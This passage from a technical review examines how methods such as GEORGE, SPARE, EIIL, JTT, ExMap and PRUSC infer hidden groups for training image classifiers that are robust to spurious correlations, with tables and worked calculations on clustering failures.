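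To measure agreement, Joshi and colleagues apply each inference method to a validation set with group labels. They reduce the true groups in each class to two, the majority and everything else, and calculate the share of examples that the method assigns to the correct group, which they call group-inference accuracy. EIIL and SPARE do not identify which of their groups is the majority, so the researchers use the assignment that gives the highest accuracy. If SPARE produces more than two clusters in a class, all but one count as the minority.

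They then plotted this accuracy against worst-group test accuracy for different hyperparameters on UrbanCars, SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun. They report strong positive correlations, slightly weaker for SPARE. The difference may be partly because SPARE trains on separate clusters, which were merged before scoring.

Joshi and colleagues propose choosing the hyperparameters of the inference stage by group-inference accuracy. The usual procedure, for every combination of settings, is to infer groups, train a full model on them and measure its worst-group validation accuracy. Scoring the groups directly avoids the full training runs, and Joshi and colleagues estimate that the search then takes about 100 times less compute. The hyperparameters of the final model still need tuning in the usual way.

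Group-inference accuracy has the same weakness as purity when the validation set is unbalanced. In SpuCoAnimals, each class has 500 majority and 25 minority validation images. A method that labels every image as majority scores 95.2%. A method that finds 20 of the 25 minority images but mislabels 40 majority images as minority is far more useful, yet it scores 91.4%. Both percentages are calculated here from the group sizes. Joshi and colleagues note that accuracy is a better measure than the lowest precision in any class for UrbanCars and SpuCoSun, whose validation groups are equal in size.

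The proposal also requires group labels for the validation set, and a user who has those could train on them instead. The benchmark includes deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer of an ERM model on group-balanced validation data. This method had higher worst-group accuracy than the best of the three inference methods on all four datasets other than Waterbirds, by 1.4 to 2.6 points.

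### What a correlation across hyperparameters cannot show

The correlation supports using agreement to reject bad settings. It is much weaker evidence of how much agreement determines accuracy, because settings that change the inferred groups can also change the training. For instance, the number of clusters in SPARE affects both how well the clusters match the true groups and how sampling weights the data. The same search also varies the final model's learning rate and weight decay.

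A few very bad settings could also produce much of the correlation. Joshi and colleagues found that the worst hyperparameters in the recommended ranges gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best ones. With failures that severe in the plot, agreement could correlate strongly with accuracy overall but still rank the good settings poorly. A rising trend among imperfect groupings also can't show where the trend levels off, which anyone who believes in a ceiling needs to know.

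A better test changes only how hard the groups are to find. SpuCoSun allows this because its two versions differ only in the inserted objects. In the fast version, each type of object is always shown as the same kind of thing. Sports equipment, for example, is always a golf ball. In the slow version it may be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, which takes a network longer to learn. Joshi and colleagues found that the inference methods mistook more minority examples for majority examples in the slow version.

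The table compares each method with one that uses true group labels in a similar way. EIIL is compared with group DRO, and JTT and SPARE with group balancing. The gap closed is calculated from the benchmark's accuracies.

| Method | Fast: worst-group accuracy | Fast: gap closed | Slow: worst-group accuracy | Slow: gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 63.5% | 98% | 55.8% | 65% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 104% | 62.2% | 81% |
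| EIIL | 64.4% | 99% | 65.9% | 101% |
| Group balancing, true labels | 64.4% | 100% | 69.9% | 100% |
| Group DRO, true labels | 64.7% | 100% | 65.5% | 100% |

JTT and SPARE did worse when the groups became harder to infer, as the correlation would predict, but EIIL did not. EIIL matched group DRO with true labels in both versions, although its standard deviations of 3.2 points in the fast version and 1.3 in the slow one could hide a small difference. Group balancing with true labels was 4 points better than EIIL in the slow version, so some of the gap between EIIL and the best results comes from the training method.

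### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, the short report from August 2026, gives both agreement and accuracy for Waterbirds. Its method blurs each training image and checks whether a fully trained ERM model changes its prediction. The idea is that the model has memorised each minority image by fine detail that the blur destroys, but recognises majority images by a coarse feature that survives. In each class, the images whose predictions change form the inferred minority, and the second model trains on equal samples from all four inferred groups.

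Over both classes, precision was 36.6% and recall was 70.4%. The same training with true labels reached 85.8% worst-group accuracy, so the method closed 82% of the gap. The next table shows the two minority groups separately. Its figures for precision and gap closed are calculated from the published counts and accuracies.

| Group | Precision | Recall | ERM | Inferred groups | True labels | Gap closed |
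|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 34% | 71% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on land | 51% | 70% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% | 82% |

Recall is almost the same for both groups, but the group with higher precision gained far more accuracy. The report argues that precision matters less than recall because giving extra weight to a majority image does little harm. It tests only one set of inferred groups, so it cannot show this, and if anything the two rows are evidence for the opposite.

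The rows differ in more than precision. Sampling equally from the four groups also balances the classes, and waterbirds are only 23% of the training set. By the balancing formula, waterbirds on land would rise from 1.2% of the training data to about 13%, an elevenfold increase, while landbirds on water would rise from 3.8% to about 9%. Some of the gain for waterbirds on land may therefore come from class balancing, which doesn't require inferred groups, but the report has no run with only the classes balanced to test this.

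*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) inferred groups with similar agreement on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 2.5 points below that obtained with true labels. In both papers, inferred groups with a precision of around one half or less came within 5 points of true labels on Waterbirds. On CelebA, GEORGE's first clusters had a precision of only 0.14 and fell more than 5 points short.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested inferred groups under harsher conditions. They started from the same biased network each time and corrected it with group DRO, deep feature reweighting or one of two methods that suppress the spurious feature inside the network. They ran every method once with true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which makes a heatmap of the parts of each image that influenced the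 prediction, then clusters the heatmaps so that a person can label a whole cluster at once.

Most of the datasets have 800 training and 200 validation images, and the spurious link holds for 98% of the examples in at least one class. Each minority group has 8 training images and 2 validation images, so a clustering that misplaces one of the 8 training images loses 12.5 percentage points of recall for that group.

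Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy struggles with such severe imbalance and with complex features, such as gender in portraits. Gender shows in many small cues, including hairstyle, make-up and the shape of the chin, whereas a watermark always appears in the same corner. They also found that the validation set had too few minority images to choose hyperparameters reliably. A group with two images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. Choosing hyperparameters by group-inference accuracy would not solve this, because when both classes have a 2% minority, the validation set contains four minority images, and a method that finds none of them scores 98%.

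## Clusters that split along irrelevant variation

Even when a minority group is large enough to find, clustering may divide the data by something other than group. Photographs of landbirds differ in pose, lighting and distance as well as background. A clustering algorithm has no information about which of these the classifier will wrongly rely on, so it divides the data wherever the features vary most.

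A calculation for k-means, which comes from no paper, shows how this works against small groups. The algorithm places examples so as to minimise their total squared distance from the centres of their clusters. Suppose a class of $N$ examples has a minority share $m$, and the centres of its two groups are a distance $d$ apart. Dividing the class by group reduces the total by $Nm(1-m)d^2$. If lighting varies independently, following a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, dividing the class at average lighting reduces it by $N(2/\pi)\sigma^2$. Of these two splits, k-means with two clusters therefore chooses the groups only if

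$$m(1-m)\,d^2>\frac2\pi\,\sigma^2.$$

For k-means to split the data by group rather than by lighting, the group centres must be at least 1.6 standard deviations of lighting apart if the groups are equal in size, and 3.7 if one group is a 5% minority. This helps explain why k-means missed small clusters in the GEORGE experiments even when they were well separated.

Clustering the features of an ERM model reduces the problem, because training on the class labels tends to remove variation that doesn't help predict the class, though not all of it.

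### When the clusters are unrelated to the groups

In the limiting case, cluster membership is independent of the group within each class. Every cluster $k$ in class $y$ then has the same mixture of groups as the class, so $P(g\mid k)=P(g\mid y)$. Suppose training gives the clusters in the class weights $q_k$ that sum to one. The share of group $g$ in the weighted class is

$$\sum_k q_k\,P(g\mid k)=P(g\mid y)\sum_k q_k=P(g\mid y).$$

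Reweighting the clusters cannot change the minority's share of its class. If landbirds on water are 5% of landbirds, they remain 5% no matter how much weight any cluster gets in training.

Group DRO can still respond to differences in loss between the clusters. If the clusters follow pose and the model does worse on birds seen from the front, group DRO will give those birds more weight. But if cluster membership is also unrelated to the loss within each group, as with random clusters, every cluster has the average loss of its class. The clusters in the worst class are then tied for the highest loss, so group DRO on clusters is the same as group DRO on classes, apart from sampling noise.

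That can still raise worst-group accuracy. Giving the two classes in CelebA equal weight raises blond men's share of the weighted training data from 0.9% to 2.9%, without using any information about gender. A method that had found no information about the groups could therefore improve on ERM, and researchers might credit the clusters for the gain.

When sampling is balanced across clusters, the number of clusters in each class also determines how much weight the class receives. If a method divides the blond class into eight clusters and the non-blond class into two, sampling equally from all ten makes 80% of the sample blond. A fair control would keep the number and sizes of the clusters and shuffle the examples among them within each class.

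### GEORGE's two controls

Sohoni and colleagues ran two such controls in the GEORGE experiments: group DRO on the classes, and group DRO on randomly assigned groups within each class, matched in size to the true groups. They present the results as bar charts and summarise them in words.

In the 2020 version of the paper, Sohoni and colleagues predict that random groups will perform much like ERM, because the average loss in each group should be close to that of its class. They report results generally comparable to ERM. However, their reasoning implies that random groups should perform like group DRO on classes, which resembles ERM only if the classes have similar losses or if giving one of them more weight makes little difference.

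CelebA seems to be an exception. In the 2020 version, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy was 52.4%, compared with 41.1% for ERM, but the paper describes GEORGE as performing poorly even against the controls. If the controls outperformed GEORGE, they beat ERM by more than 11 points without any useful groups.

Class balance may not explain all of that difference. On CelebA, GEORGE and both controls used a weight decay of 0.1, compared with 0.0001 for the ERM baseline, and a learning rate ten times lower. The gap was even wider on Waterbirds. Comparing GEORGE with the controls, rather than with ERM, separates the effect of the clusters from that of the stronger regularisation.

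The random groups were not a perfect control for GEORGE's clusters either. Group DRO used the same adjustment for group size as PG-DRO, $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, with $C=2$ on Waterbirds. A random group of 56 waterbirds therefore receives an adjustment of 0.27, while GEORGE's best cluster for waterbirds on land, with about 270 birds, receives 0.12. The control puts more emphasis on a smaller, arbitrary set of birds, of which fewer than three on average would be on land.

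### Harmless and harmful splits

Clusters can split along irrelevant variation without mixing the groups. On ISIC, GEORGE often divided benign lesions with a coloured patch by patch colour. It put lesions with and without a patch in different clusters more than 99% of the time, so these extra splits mostly divided a group that it had already separated.

When every cluster is pure, a group's error rate is a weighted average of the error rates in its clusters, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Splitting a group into two pure clusters therefore preserves the guarantee for group DRO, but it can have a large effect under balanced sampling. The table, calculated for this comparison, shows five ways of dividing 1,000 landbirds, 50 of them on water.

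| Division | Clusters (land + water) | Water share with equal sampling | Highest water share with any weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| By background | 950+0, 0+50 | 50% | 100% |
| By background, land birds also by pose | 475+0, 475+0, 0+50 | 33% | 100% |
| By background, land birds into ten | ten of 95+0, 0+50 | 9% | 100% |
| By background and pose | 475+0, 475+0, 0+25, 0+25 | 50% | 100% |
| By pose only | 475+25, 475+25 | 5% | 5% |

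All the clusters in the third row are pure, yet equal sampling only raises the share of birds on water from 5% to 9%. Group DRO could still give the small cluster most of the weight. In the last row, neither method can change the mixture.

According to *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021), when group DRO gives such a mixed group more weight, it also gives more weight to the group's examples that follow the spurious link, so the model can continue to rely on that link. The paper predicts this problem for groups from unsupervised clustering.

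A related approach, group invariant learning, looks for features whose link with the label is the same in every group. A split by pose doesn't help here either, because the background predicts the label equally well in both clusters. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) gives two conditions for useful groups. Roughly, the link between the spurious feature and the label must differ between groups, and the mix of classes must be the same in each. Even when clusters match the spurious feature, combining them into groups at random guarantees neither condition.

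### The cost of many small clusters

Using more clusters makes it more likely that at least one split follows the spurious attribute. However, it also makes the clusters smaller, so the estimates of their losses are noisier, and group DRO acts on the highest estimate. Even if every cluster has the same true loss, the highest of many noisy estimates will usually be too high.

The next table assumes that a model has a true error rate of 5% on every cluster in a class of 1,000 examples, and that mistakes occur independently. It gives the average observed error rate in the worst cluster. The calculation is not taken from a paper.

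| Clusters | Examples in each | Average error rate in the worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 6% |
| 5 | 200 | 7% |
| 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 25 | 40 | 13% |
| 100 | 10 | 28% |

With 100 clusters, the worst one appears to have more than five times the true error rate. Extra training on it would mostly teach the model a few examples that happened to be difficult. Group DRO also adds noise at each training step because it updates its weights from small batches. With 200 clusters and a batch of 128 images, the average cluster contributes less than one image per batch. This batch noise partly averages out over many steps, but a small cluster keeps the same chance mix of examples throughout training.

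Sohoni and colleagues measured how the number of clusters affects GEORGE's worst-group accuracy on U-MNIST, where each class contains five digits. Accuracy was 95.0% with two clusters per class, 96.3% with five, 95.9% with ten, 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100. Ordinary training (ERM) reached 93.9%, so GEORGE did worse than ERM with 100 clusters per class. They report similar trends on the other datasets and attribute the decline to clusters becoming fragmented and less meaningful.

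When the number of clusters increased from five to 100, worst-group accuracy fell by 5.5 points, while purity probably rose, since smaller clusters of digits tend to be purer. The paper does not report purity for these runs.

Small validation clusters may have contributed to that fall along with training noise, because they make GEORGE's choice of which version to keep less reliable. Dividing the 12,000 validation images among 200 clusters leaves about 60 in each, so one mistake changes a cluster's accuracy by 1.7 points. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of training noise.

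GEORGE's default procedure limits the fragmentation. It tries two to ten clusters per class, keeps the number with the best silhouette score, then divides each cluster into five. It accepts a smaller cluster only if it exceeds a minimum size and its examples have a higher silhouette score than they did before the division. Sohoni and colleagues skipped the subdivision when clustering one-dimensional data, as in Waterbirds and in CelebA with GEORGE's own features, because it tended to split intervals strangely.

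### The two kinds of seven

A difference in handwriting can raise the silhouette score just as a difference between digits can. In 60% of runs on U-MNIST, GEORGE split the sevens into two clusters by writing style. The smaller cluster often consisted of crossed sevens and lowered worst-cluster accuracy.

Judged against the labelled groups, this split is mostly harmless because it only cuts one digit in two. But group DRO may give crossed sevens weight that it would otherwise give the rare eights. GEORGE's worst-group accuracy was 1.1 points below the result with true labels. The paper does not compare the runs that split the sevens with those that did not, so it is unknown how much the split contributed to this gap.

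Whether the variation is irrelevant also depends on what the user wants from the model. A bank that uses a model to read handwritten cheques would want to know if the model does badly on crossed sevens.

### Clustering heatmaps instead of features

If irrelevant features cause bad clusters, removing them before clustering should help. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (*ExMap*, 2024) try to remove them using explanation heatmaps, which score each pixel by how much it contributed to a prediction. They argue that features mix the spurious attribute with information that doesn't affect the prediction, while heatmaps leave that information out.

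ExMap applies the idea in four steps:

1. Train an ERM model and run it on a validation set without group labels.
2. Make a heatmap for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the pixels.
3. Shrink the heatmaps, cluster them all together, and combine each cluster with the class labels to form inferred groups.
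4. Pass these groups to an existing robust training method, usually deep feature reweighting.

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran deep feature reweighting with groups from GEORGE-style feature clusters, which makes the comparison much fairer. The table shows worst-group accuracy. In the UrbanCars rows, only the named attribute defines the groups.

| Dataset | ERM | Feature clusters | Heatmap clusters | True validation labels |
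|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 39.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| UrbanCars, background | 55.6% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| UrbanCars, object | 50.8% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 84.7% |

Heatmaps did better on every dataset, by 0.8 to 2.3 points. They beat the original GEORGE results, which were 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA, by far more. Feature clusters with deep feature reweighting already achieved almost all of that larger gain, so it cannot come from the heatmaps.

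The last column also gives an upper bound on the harm irrelevant variation could have done. On CelebA, replacing the feature clusters with true labels added 3.6 points, but that gain comes from correcting every kind of clustering error. Heatmaps recovered 1.1 of those points. On UrbanCars, true labels added about 8 points and heatmaps added 2.3.

We can learn very little about the clusters from the Waterbirds result, because each class in the validation set is already split evenly between land and water backgrounds, according to the counts in the supplement to *ExMap*. Even random clusters would give the last layer nearly balanced data. Clusters unrelated to the background could therefore also explain why k-means and a more elaborate clustering algorithm performed almost equally well on Waterbirds, which Chakraborty and colleagues take as a sign that ExMap is robust to the choice of algorithm.

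In another test, they removed the backgrounds from the Waterbirds test images. Average accuracy fell by 17.5 points with heatmap clusters and 23.3 with feature clusters, and they interpret the smaller fall as less reliance on the background. But accuracy fell by 29.9 points with true group labels, which contain no irrelevant splits, so the size of the fall can't be a reliable measure of how well the clusters matched the groups.

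The strongest result for heatmaps comes from UrbanCars with both spurious attributes present. For cars with an unusual background and an unusual object, accuracy was 69.0 points below average with ERM, 63.4 with feature clusters, 30.7 with heatmap clusters and 14.2 with true labels. Feature clusters narrowed the gap by only 5.6 points compared with ERM, perhaps because they followed irrelevant variation, found only one of the two attributes, or put the rare cars in the same clusters as common ones. Precision and recall for each group would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports neither. Its direct evidence of group recovery is a plot of the heatmap clusters on the object version of UrbanCars, where they resemble the true groups.

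Heatmaps could also help by exposing the model's mistakes. ExMap explains the class the model predicted, which may be wrong. If heatmaps for "landbird" and "waterbird" look different, the clusters will partly follow the predictions, and combining them with the true classes will pick out the mistakes. JTT uses the model's mistakes without any heatmaps. Heatmaps don't remove all irrelevant variation, because the same bird produces different maps on the left and right of a photograph.

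A direct test would keep the clustering algorithm and the retraining fixed, remove one known source of variation such as pose, and measure precision and recall before and after. Without such a test, ExMap's gains are consistent with irrelevant variation being the cause, but they don't establish it.

Later results also suggest that heatmaps are not a general solution. In Delzer and Bender's 2026 experiments, SpRAy, the heatmap clustering method that inspired ExMap's, struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. Their validation data kept the spurious correlation, unlike the Waterbirds validation set. They argue that earlier evaluations used validation sets with many minority examples, which made hyperparameters artificially easy to tune and overstated how robust the methods would be in practice.

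## Clusters that merge the minority with the majority

Clusters can reflect the background of every photograph and still merge a small group with a large one. This sometimes happens because separating a few examples barely reduces the quantity the algorithm minimises, and sometimes because the features do not leave the minority well separated from the majority.

### Why k-means cuts the majority in two

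The calculations in this part are not taken from any paper. They use a class of 1,000 landbird images, with 475 in dense forest, 475 in open woodland and 50 on water. To keep the arithmetic simple, all images of one kind have identical features, so the class consists of three points. The forest and woodland points are 1 unit apart. The water point is equally far from both, at a distance $d$ from their midpoint.

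K-means with two clusters can isolate the birds on water. Every bird on land is then half a unit from the centre of its cluster, and the total squared error is 950 × 0.25, or 237.5. Alternatively, it can separate forest from woodland and put the birds on water with one of them, which gives an error of

$$\frac{475\times50}{525}\left(d^2+\tfrac14\right).$$

| Distance $d$ | Error when water is isolated | Error when forest and woodland are separated |
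|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.5 | 56.5 |
| 2 | 237.5 | 192.3 |
| 3 | 237.5 | 418.5 |

The two errors are equal at $d=\sqrt5$, or about 2.24. At a distance of 2, the birds on water are twice as far from either land point as those points are from each other, and k-means still does better by merging them. In general, if the minority's share of the class is $m$ and the two halves of the majority are a distance $a$ apart, isolating the minority has the lower error only when

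$$d>\frac{a}{2\sqrt m}.$$

That is 1.1 times $a$ for a 20% minority, 2.2 times for 5%, and 4.6 times for a group as rare as the eights in U-MNIST.

The merged clustering has a purity of 95.0%, the same as a single cluster. Its precision for landbirds on water is 9.5%. Sampling equally from the two clusters would make these birds 4.8% of the landbirds, slightly less than before.

K-means can also miss the better solution when there is one. It alternates between assigning examples to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its examples, and it stops when nothing changes. In this example, the merged clustering is a stopping point for any $d$ up to 10.5. Using several random starts helps, but only about one in ten random starting pairs of birds includes a bird on water.

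Groups that are spread out cause a similar problem. Suppose the clustering uses a single number per example, as GEORGE did on Waterbirds. The majority's values follow a bell curve, and those of a 5% minority follow another of the same width. The table shows the minority's cluster in the best two-cluster split.

| Distance between the centres, in standard deviations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
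| 4 | 16% | over 99% |
| 4.5 | 22% | over 99% |
| 5 | 82% | over 99% |
| 6 | 97% | over 99% |

When the centres are four standard deviations apart, a boundary halfway between them would put about 98% of each group on the correct side, but k-means places its boundary well inside the majority. GEORGE's best cluster for waterbirds on land also had low precision (0.19) and high recall (0.91), although this doesn't prove that the cause was the same.

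A Gaussian mixture, which describes a class as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, would handle this second example because the data fit its assumptions. Real features are less regular, and a mixture may use its extra clouds to fit an oddly shaped majority. In the GEORGE experiments, both mixtures and k-means often missed small, well-separated clusters. Sohoni and colleagues judged this from plots and give no failure rate.

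### How GEORGE recovers small clusters

The obvious fix is to allow more clusters, but a user doesn't know how many are needed. GEORGE decides with the silhouette score. For one example, let $u$ be the average distance to the other members of its cluster and $v$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s=\frac{v-u}{\max(u,v)},$$

which is close to 1 for a well-placed example, 0 for one on a border and negative for one that is closer to another cluster.

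For the three points at $d=2$, the average silhouette score is 0.86 when two clusters separate forest from woodland, and only 0.77 when they isolate the birds on water. Choosing the two-cluster split with the higher score therefore gives the same wrong answer as k-means. Three clusters score a perfect 1, so a search over the number of clusters finds the minority here.

Such a search can fail on messier data, because the score is an average over all examples. Increasing the score of every bird on water from 0 to 1 raises the class average by only 0.05, and a slightly worse fit among the 950 other birds would cancel that. GEORGE therefore follows the search with overclustering, which splits every cluster again and keeps only the fragments that are large enough and score higher than before.

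The comparison covers only the fragment's own examples, so the majority no longer outweighs the minority. The birds on water have an average score of 0.09 when they share a cluster with the forest birds and 1 when they have their own, so GEORGE would keep the fragment. Dividing the forest birds at random would lower their score to 0, so GEORGE would undo the split.

Sohoni and colleagues report that the full procedure performs significantly better than standard clustering, but by the paper's thresholds it still missed the eights in one of five U-MNIST runs. The size limit also cannot distinguish an accidental fragment from a real but tiny group. GEORGE skipped the overclustering on Waterbirds and CelebA, so the low precision on those datasets (0.14 for blond men in CelebA) does not test the remedy.

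### How many clusters PRUSC needs

*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) tested PRUSC with different numbers of clusters on CelebA, whose four groups might suggest using four clusters. PRUSC runs k-means on the features of a fully trained ERM model.

| Clusters | Purity for hair colour | Purity for gender | Worst-group accuracy over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.55% | 96.48% | generally low, varies between runs |
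| 8 | 97.01% | 97.32% | fairly stable |
| 16 | 97.00% | 97.80% | fairly stable |

Accuracy was low and unstable for every number of clusters below eight. The paper attributes this to lower purity, which makes it harder for PRUSC to draw a balanced sample of the groups. However, purity was already above 95% with four clusters and rose by less than 1.5 points with eight. Purity for the four groups may not have risen at all, because it could be anywhere from 92.0% to 95.6% with four clusters and from 94.3% to 97.0% with eight.

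Such a small difference could still matter. The rise in purity for hair colour corresponds to about 2,400 images, and the training set contains only 1,387 blond men. The rise could come from isolating most of them, or it could have nothing to do with them. Recall and precision for blond men would show which, but the paper doesn't report them. The k-means example suggests a reason for the instability. With few clusters, whether a small group gets its own cluster may depend on where the algorithm starts.

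PRUSC does not pass its clusters to group DRO. It uses them to remove connections from the trained network, in three steps:

1. Choose a subset of about 10% of the training data, with the same number of images from each class. Start with every image whose cluster belongs at least 90% to another class, then fill up evenly from the remaining clusters that contain the class.
2. Freeze the network's weights and learn which ones to keep. The loss favours correct predictions and few connections. A contrastive term pulls together the features of images that share a class but not a cluster, and pushes apart the features of images that share a cluster.
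3. Delete the other connections, about half of the total, and train what is left on the subset for a few epochs.

The contrastive term is meant to break up clusters that follow gender or another spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 49.7% with ERM to 89.7%, slightly above the paper's 88.7% for group DRO with true labels.

For PRUSC, the harm from a merged cluster depends on which majority the minority joins. If k-means puts blond men in clusters dominated by dark-haired men, PRUSC's first step selects all of them. In a subset with 8,000 blond people, blond men would then make up 17% of the blond images. If k-means instead scatters them among blond women, their share stays near 6%. Purity computed over the four groups does not distinguish between these two errors.

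The clusters affect both the subset and the contrastive term, so the test with different numbers of clusters changes both together. An ablation with a smaller network gives some idea of how much each matters. Worst-group accuracy was 48.5% with ERM, 79.5% after retraining only the last layer on the subset, and 89.6% with the full method. Pruning without the contrastive term gave 41.8%, even with training on the subset afterwards. Using the true gender labels instead of clusters for contrastive learning gave 84.8%, so closer agreement with gender did not help. The paper suggests that the contrastive loss works better with batches drawn from clusters.

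### What SPARE needs from the features

Clustering cannot separate groups that overlap in the features, no matter how many clusters are used. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023) analyse when a network's output separates the minority from the majority. Their method, SPARE, relies on finding that point early in training.

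The analysis treats an image as the sum of a class feature $v_c$, a spurious feature $v_s$ and noise. At the start of training, a wide two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model. For an image in class $c$, the two features then push the output towards the correct label in proportion to

$$\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $n_c$ is the number in class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with the spurious feature in class $c$ and in the other class, $c'$.

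Suppose there are 1,000 landbirds and 1,000 waterbirds, with 95% of each on their usual background. The fraction is 0.5 for the class feature, 0.45 for a land background and −0.45 for a water background. If bird and background are equally strong features, landbirds on land score 0.95 and landbirds on water 0.05, which is easy to cluster. If the background is half as strong, its square is a quarter as large, and the scores are 0.61 and 0.39. Noise can then blur them together. (The example is calculated here from the formula in the paper.)

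A second result covers a slightly later stage, when the linear approximation has converged. It depends on each feature's noise-to-signal ratio (its variation divided by its strength). If the spurious feature's ratio is a tenth of the class feature's, the class feature contributes at most about 0.14 to the output on a majority example, on a scale where the labels are 1 and −1. If the spurious feature's ratio is half the class feature's, the limit rises to 0.71, and the spurious feature may no longer be clear from the output.

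SPARE applies the theory by clustering a model's outputs after one or two epochs. It then trains a new model, drawing each example with a probability proportional to $1/|C|^\lambda$, where $|C|$ is the size of the example's cluster. With $\lambda=1$, every cluster in a class appears equally often. With $\lambda=2$, if a class has clusters of 950 and 50, the small one provides 95% of the sample. Raising $\lambda$ to 2 can compensate for low precision, but it makes minority examples that were merged into the large cluster appear even less often.

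Yang and colleagues also paired SPARE's clusters with other training methods on Waterbirds.

| Groups | Training method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Group DRO | 76.2% |
| EIIL | Group DRO | 83.5% |
| SPARE | Group DRO | 87.6% |
| SPARE | JTT's repetition of examples | 86.2% |
| SPARE | SPARE's sampling | 91.6% |

The first three rows suggest that better groups raise worst-group accuracy by up to 11.4 points. But GEORGE's figure comes from runs tuned without group labels, while the other runs used a validation set that had them. GEORGE reached 83.8% when Sohoni and colleagues chose its stopping point with true validation labels, which would reduce the difference to 3.8 points. The last three rows differ by 5.4 points even though they use the same inferred groups.

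A test on Restricted ImageNet, which groups images from a large photograph collection into nine broad classes, measured each method's recall directly. SPARE's clusters showed that the network associated green leaves with insects. Yang and colleagues then labelled the backgrounds of the insect and frog images by hand and used those labels to tune the rival methods.

| Method | Minority recall | Worst-group accuracy |
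|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 78.8% | 69.2% |
| JTT | 82.6% | 75.0% |
| GEORGE | 85.4% | 80.8% |
| SPARE | 92.8% | 92.3% |

Accuracy rises with recall in every row, and ERM, at 80.8%, is more accurate than two of the methods. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the methods also differ in how they train, and the labels describe a correlation that SPARE had found, which favours SPARE. The accuracies for the frog minority are also consistent with a group of only 26 test images, in which case the difference between 80.8% and 92.3% is three images.

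Yang and colleagues argue that merging does more damage when there are two spurious attributes, because a method that finds only part of the minority has to give that part a very high weight, which can teach the model the second spurious link. On UrbanCars, SPARE reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy, against 55.8% for JTT and 50.6% for EIIL. With more careful tuning, Joshi and colleagues later measured 80.5% for SPARE, 68.3% for JTT and 78.9% for EIIL, which weakened the argument because EIIL's deficit nearly disappeared.

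### A spurious feature that networks learn late

SpuCoSun tests what happens when the spurious feature gives a weaker early signal. In the slow version, the object paired with each kind of place comes in three varieties instead of one, so networks take longer to learn it, but in both versions they learn the object before the place.

The usual object appears in 98.5% of the images in each class, and each of the three unusual objects appears in 0.5%. The paper gives 28,092 as the total number of training images in one place and as the number per class in another, so each minority group has either about 35 images or about 140. Either number is small enough that a clustering algorithm could fail to separate the group from the majority.

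ERM had lower worst-group accuracy in the fast version (21.9%) than in the slow version (29.3%). JTT and SPARE instead scored lower in the slow version, by 7.7 and 4.1 points respectively.

Joshi and colleagues attribute the drop to what the early model has learned. If it learns to recognise golf balls almost at once, its output depends mainly on the object, so its output for a recreational place with a watermelon resembles its output for a residential place. If it learns the object more slowly, its output also depends on the place. Its output for the watermelon image is then closer to its output for the rest of the class, and clustering may put the image in the majority. JTT has the same difficulty, because the early model may classify the image correctly. This explanation fits their finding that the methods placed more minority examples in the majority in the slow version.

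If they measured this on the validation set, as they did for group-inference accuracy, the problem could be worse in training. Minority groups make up three quarters of each class in that validation set but 1.5% in training, and k-means separates large groups much more easily.

SPARE did worse in the slow version even though group balancing with true labels did 5.5 points better there, so the task had become easier to fix. Part of SPARE's drop may come from inferring the groups too soon. The published search ranges for the benchmark's new datasets include only one or two epochs for this stage, and a feature that takes longer to learn might show up more clearly after three or four. Waiting is also risky, because the model learns more about the place too.

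### Whether EIIL fits the explanation

EIIL's accuracy did not fall in the slow version. It should have fallen if slow learning spoils the groups for every method that relies on an early model.

One possibility is that EIIL's groups got worse but better ones would have improved group DRO's accuracy very little, since EIIL already matched group DRO with true labels in both versions. Poor groups can lower the accuracy of SPARE's sampling more in the slow version, where balancing the true groups gives almost 70%.

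EIIL may also need less from the early model. It searches for the split most sensitive to rescaling, which doesn't require the minority to form a separate cluster or be misclassified. It might be enough for the early model to depend partly on the object. Precision and recall for EIIL alone, in each version, would help decide between these explanations.

Joshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, and the pattern reversed.

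| Network | Method | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| ResNet-50 | EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Vision transformer | SPARE | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| Vision transformer | EIIL | 86.7% | 83.1% |

With the transformer, SPARE improved in the slow version and EIIL lost 3.6 points, far more than its standard deviation of 0.1. The objects were the same, so their variety alone cannot determine which method merges the groups. Both networks were pretrained on a large collection of captioned images, and the transformer's features may distinguish the objects well enough for SPARE even with three of each kind. That would not explain EIIL's loss, and the paper gives no group-inference figures for the transformer to show whether EIIL's groups became less accurate.

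## Clusters that follow difficulty instead of the spurious attribute

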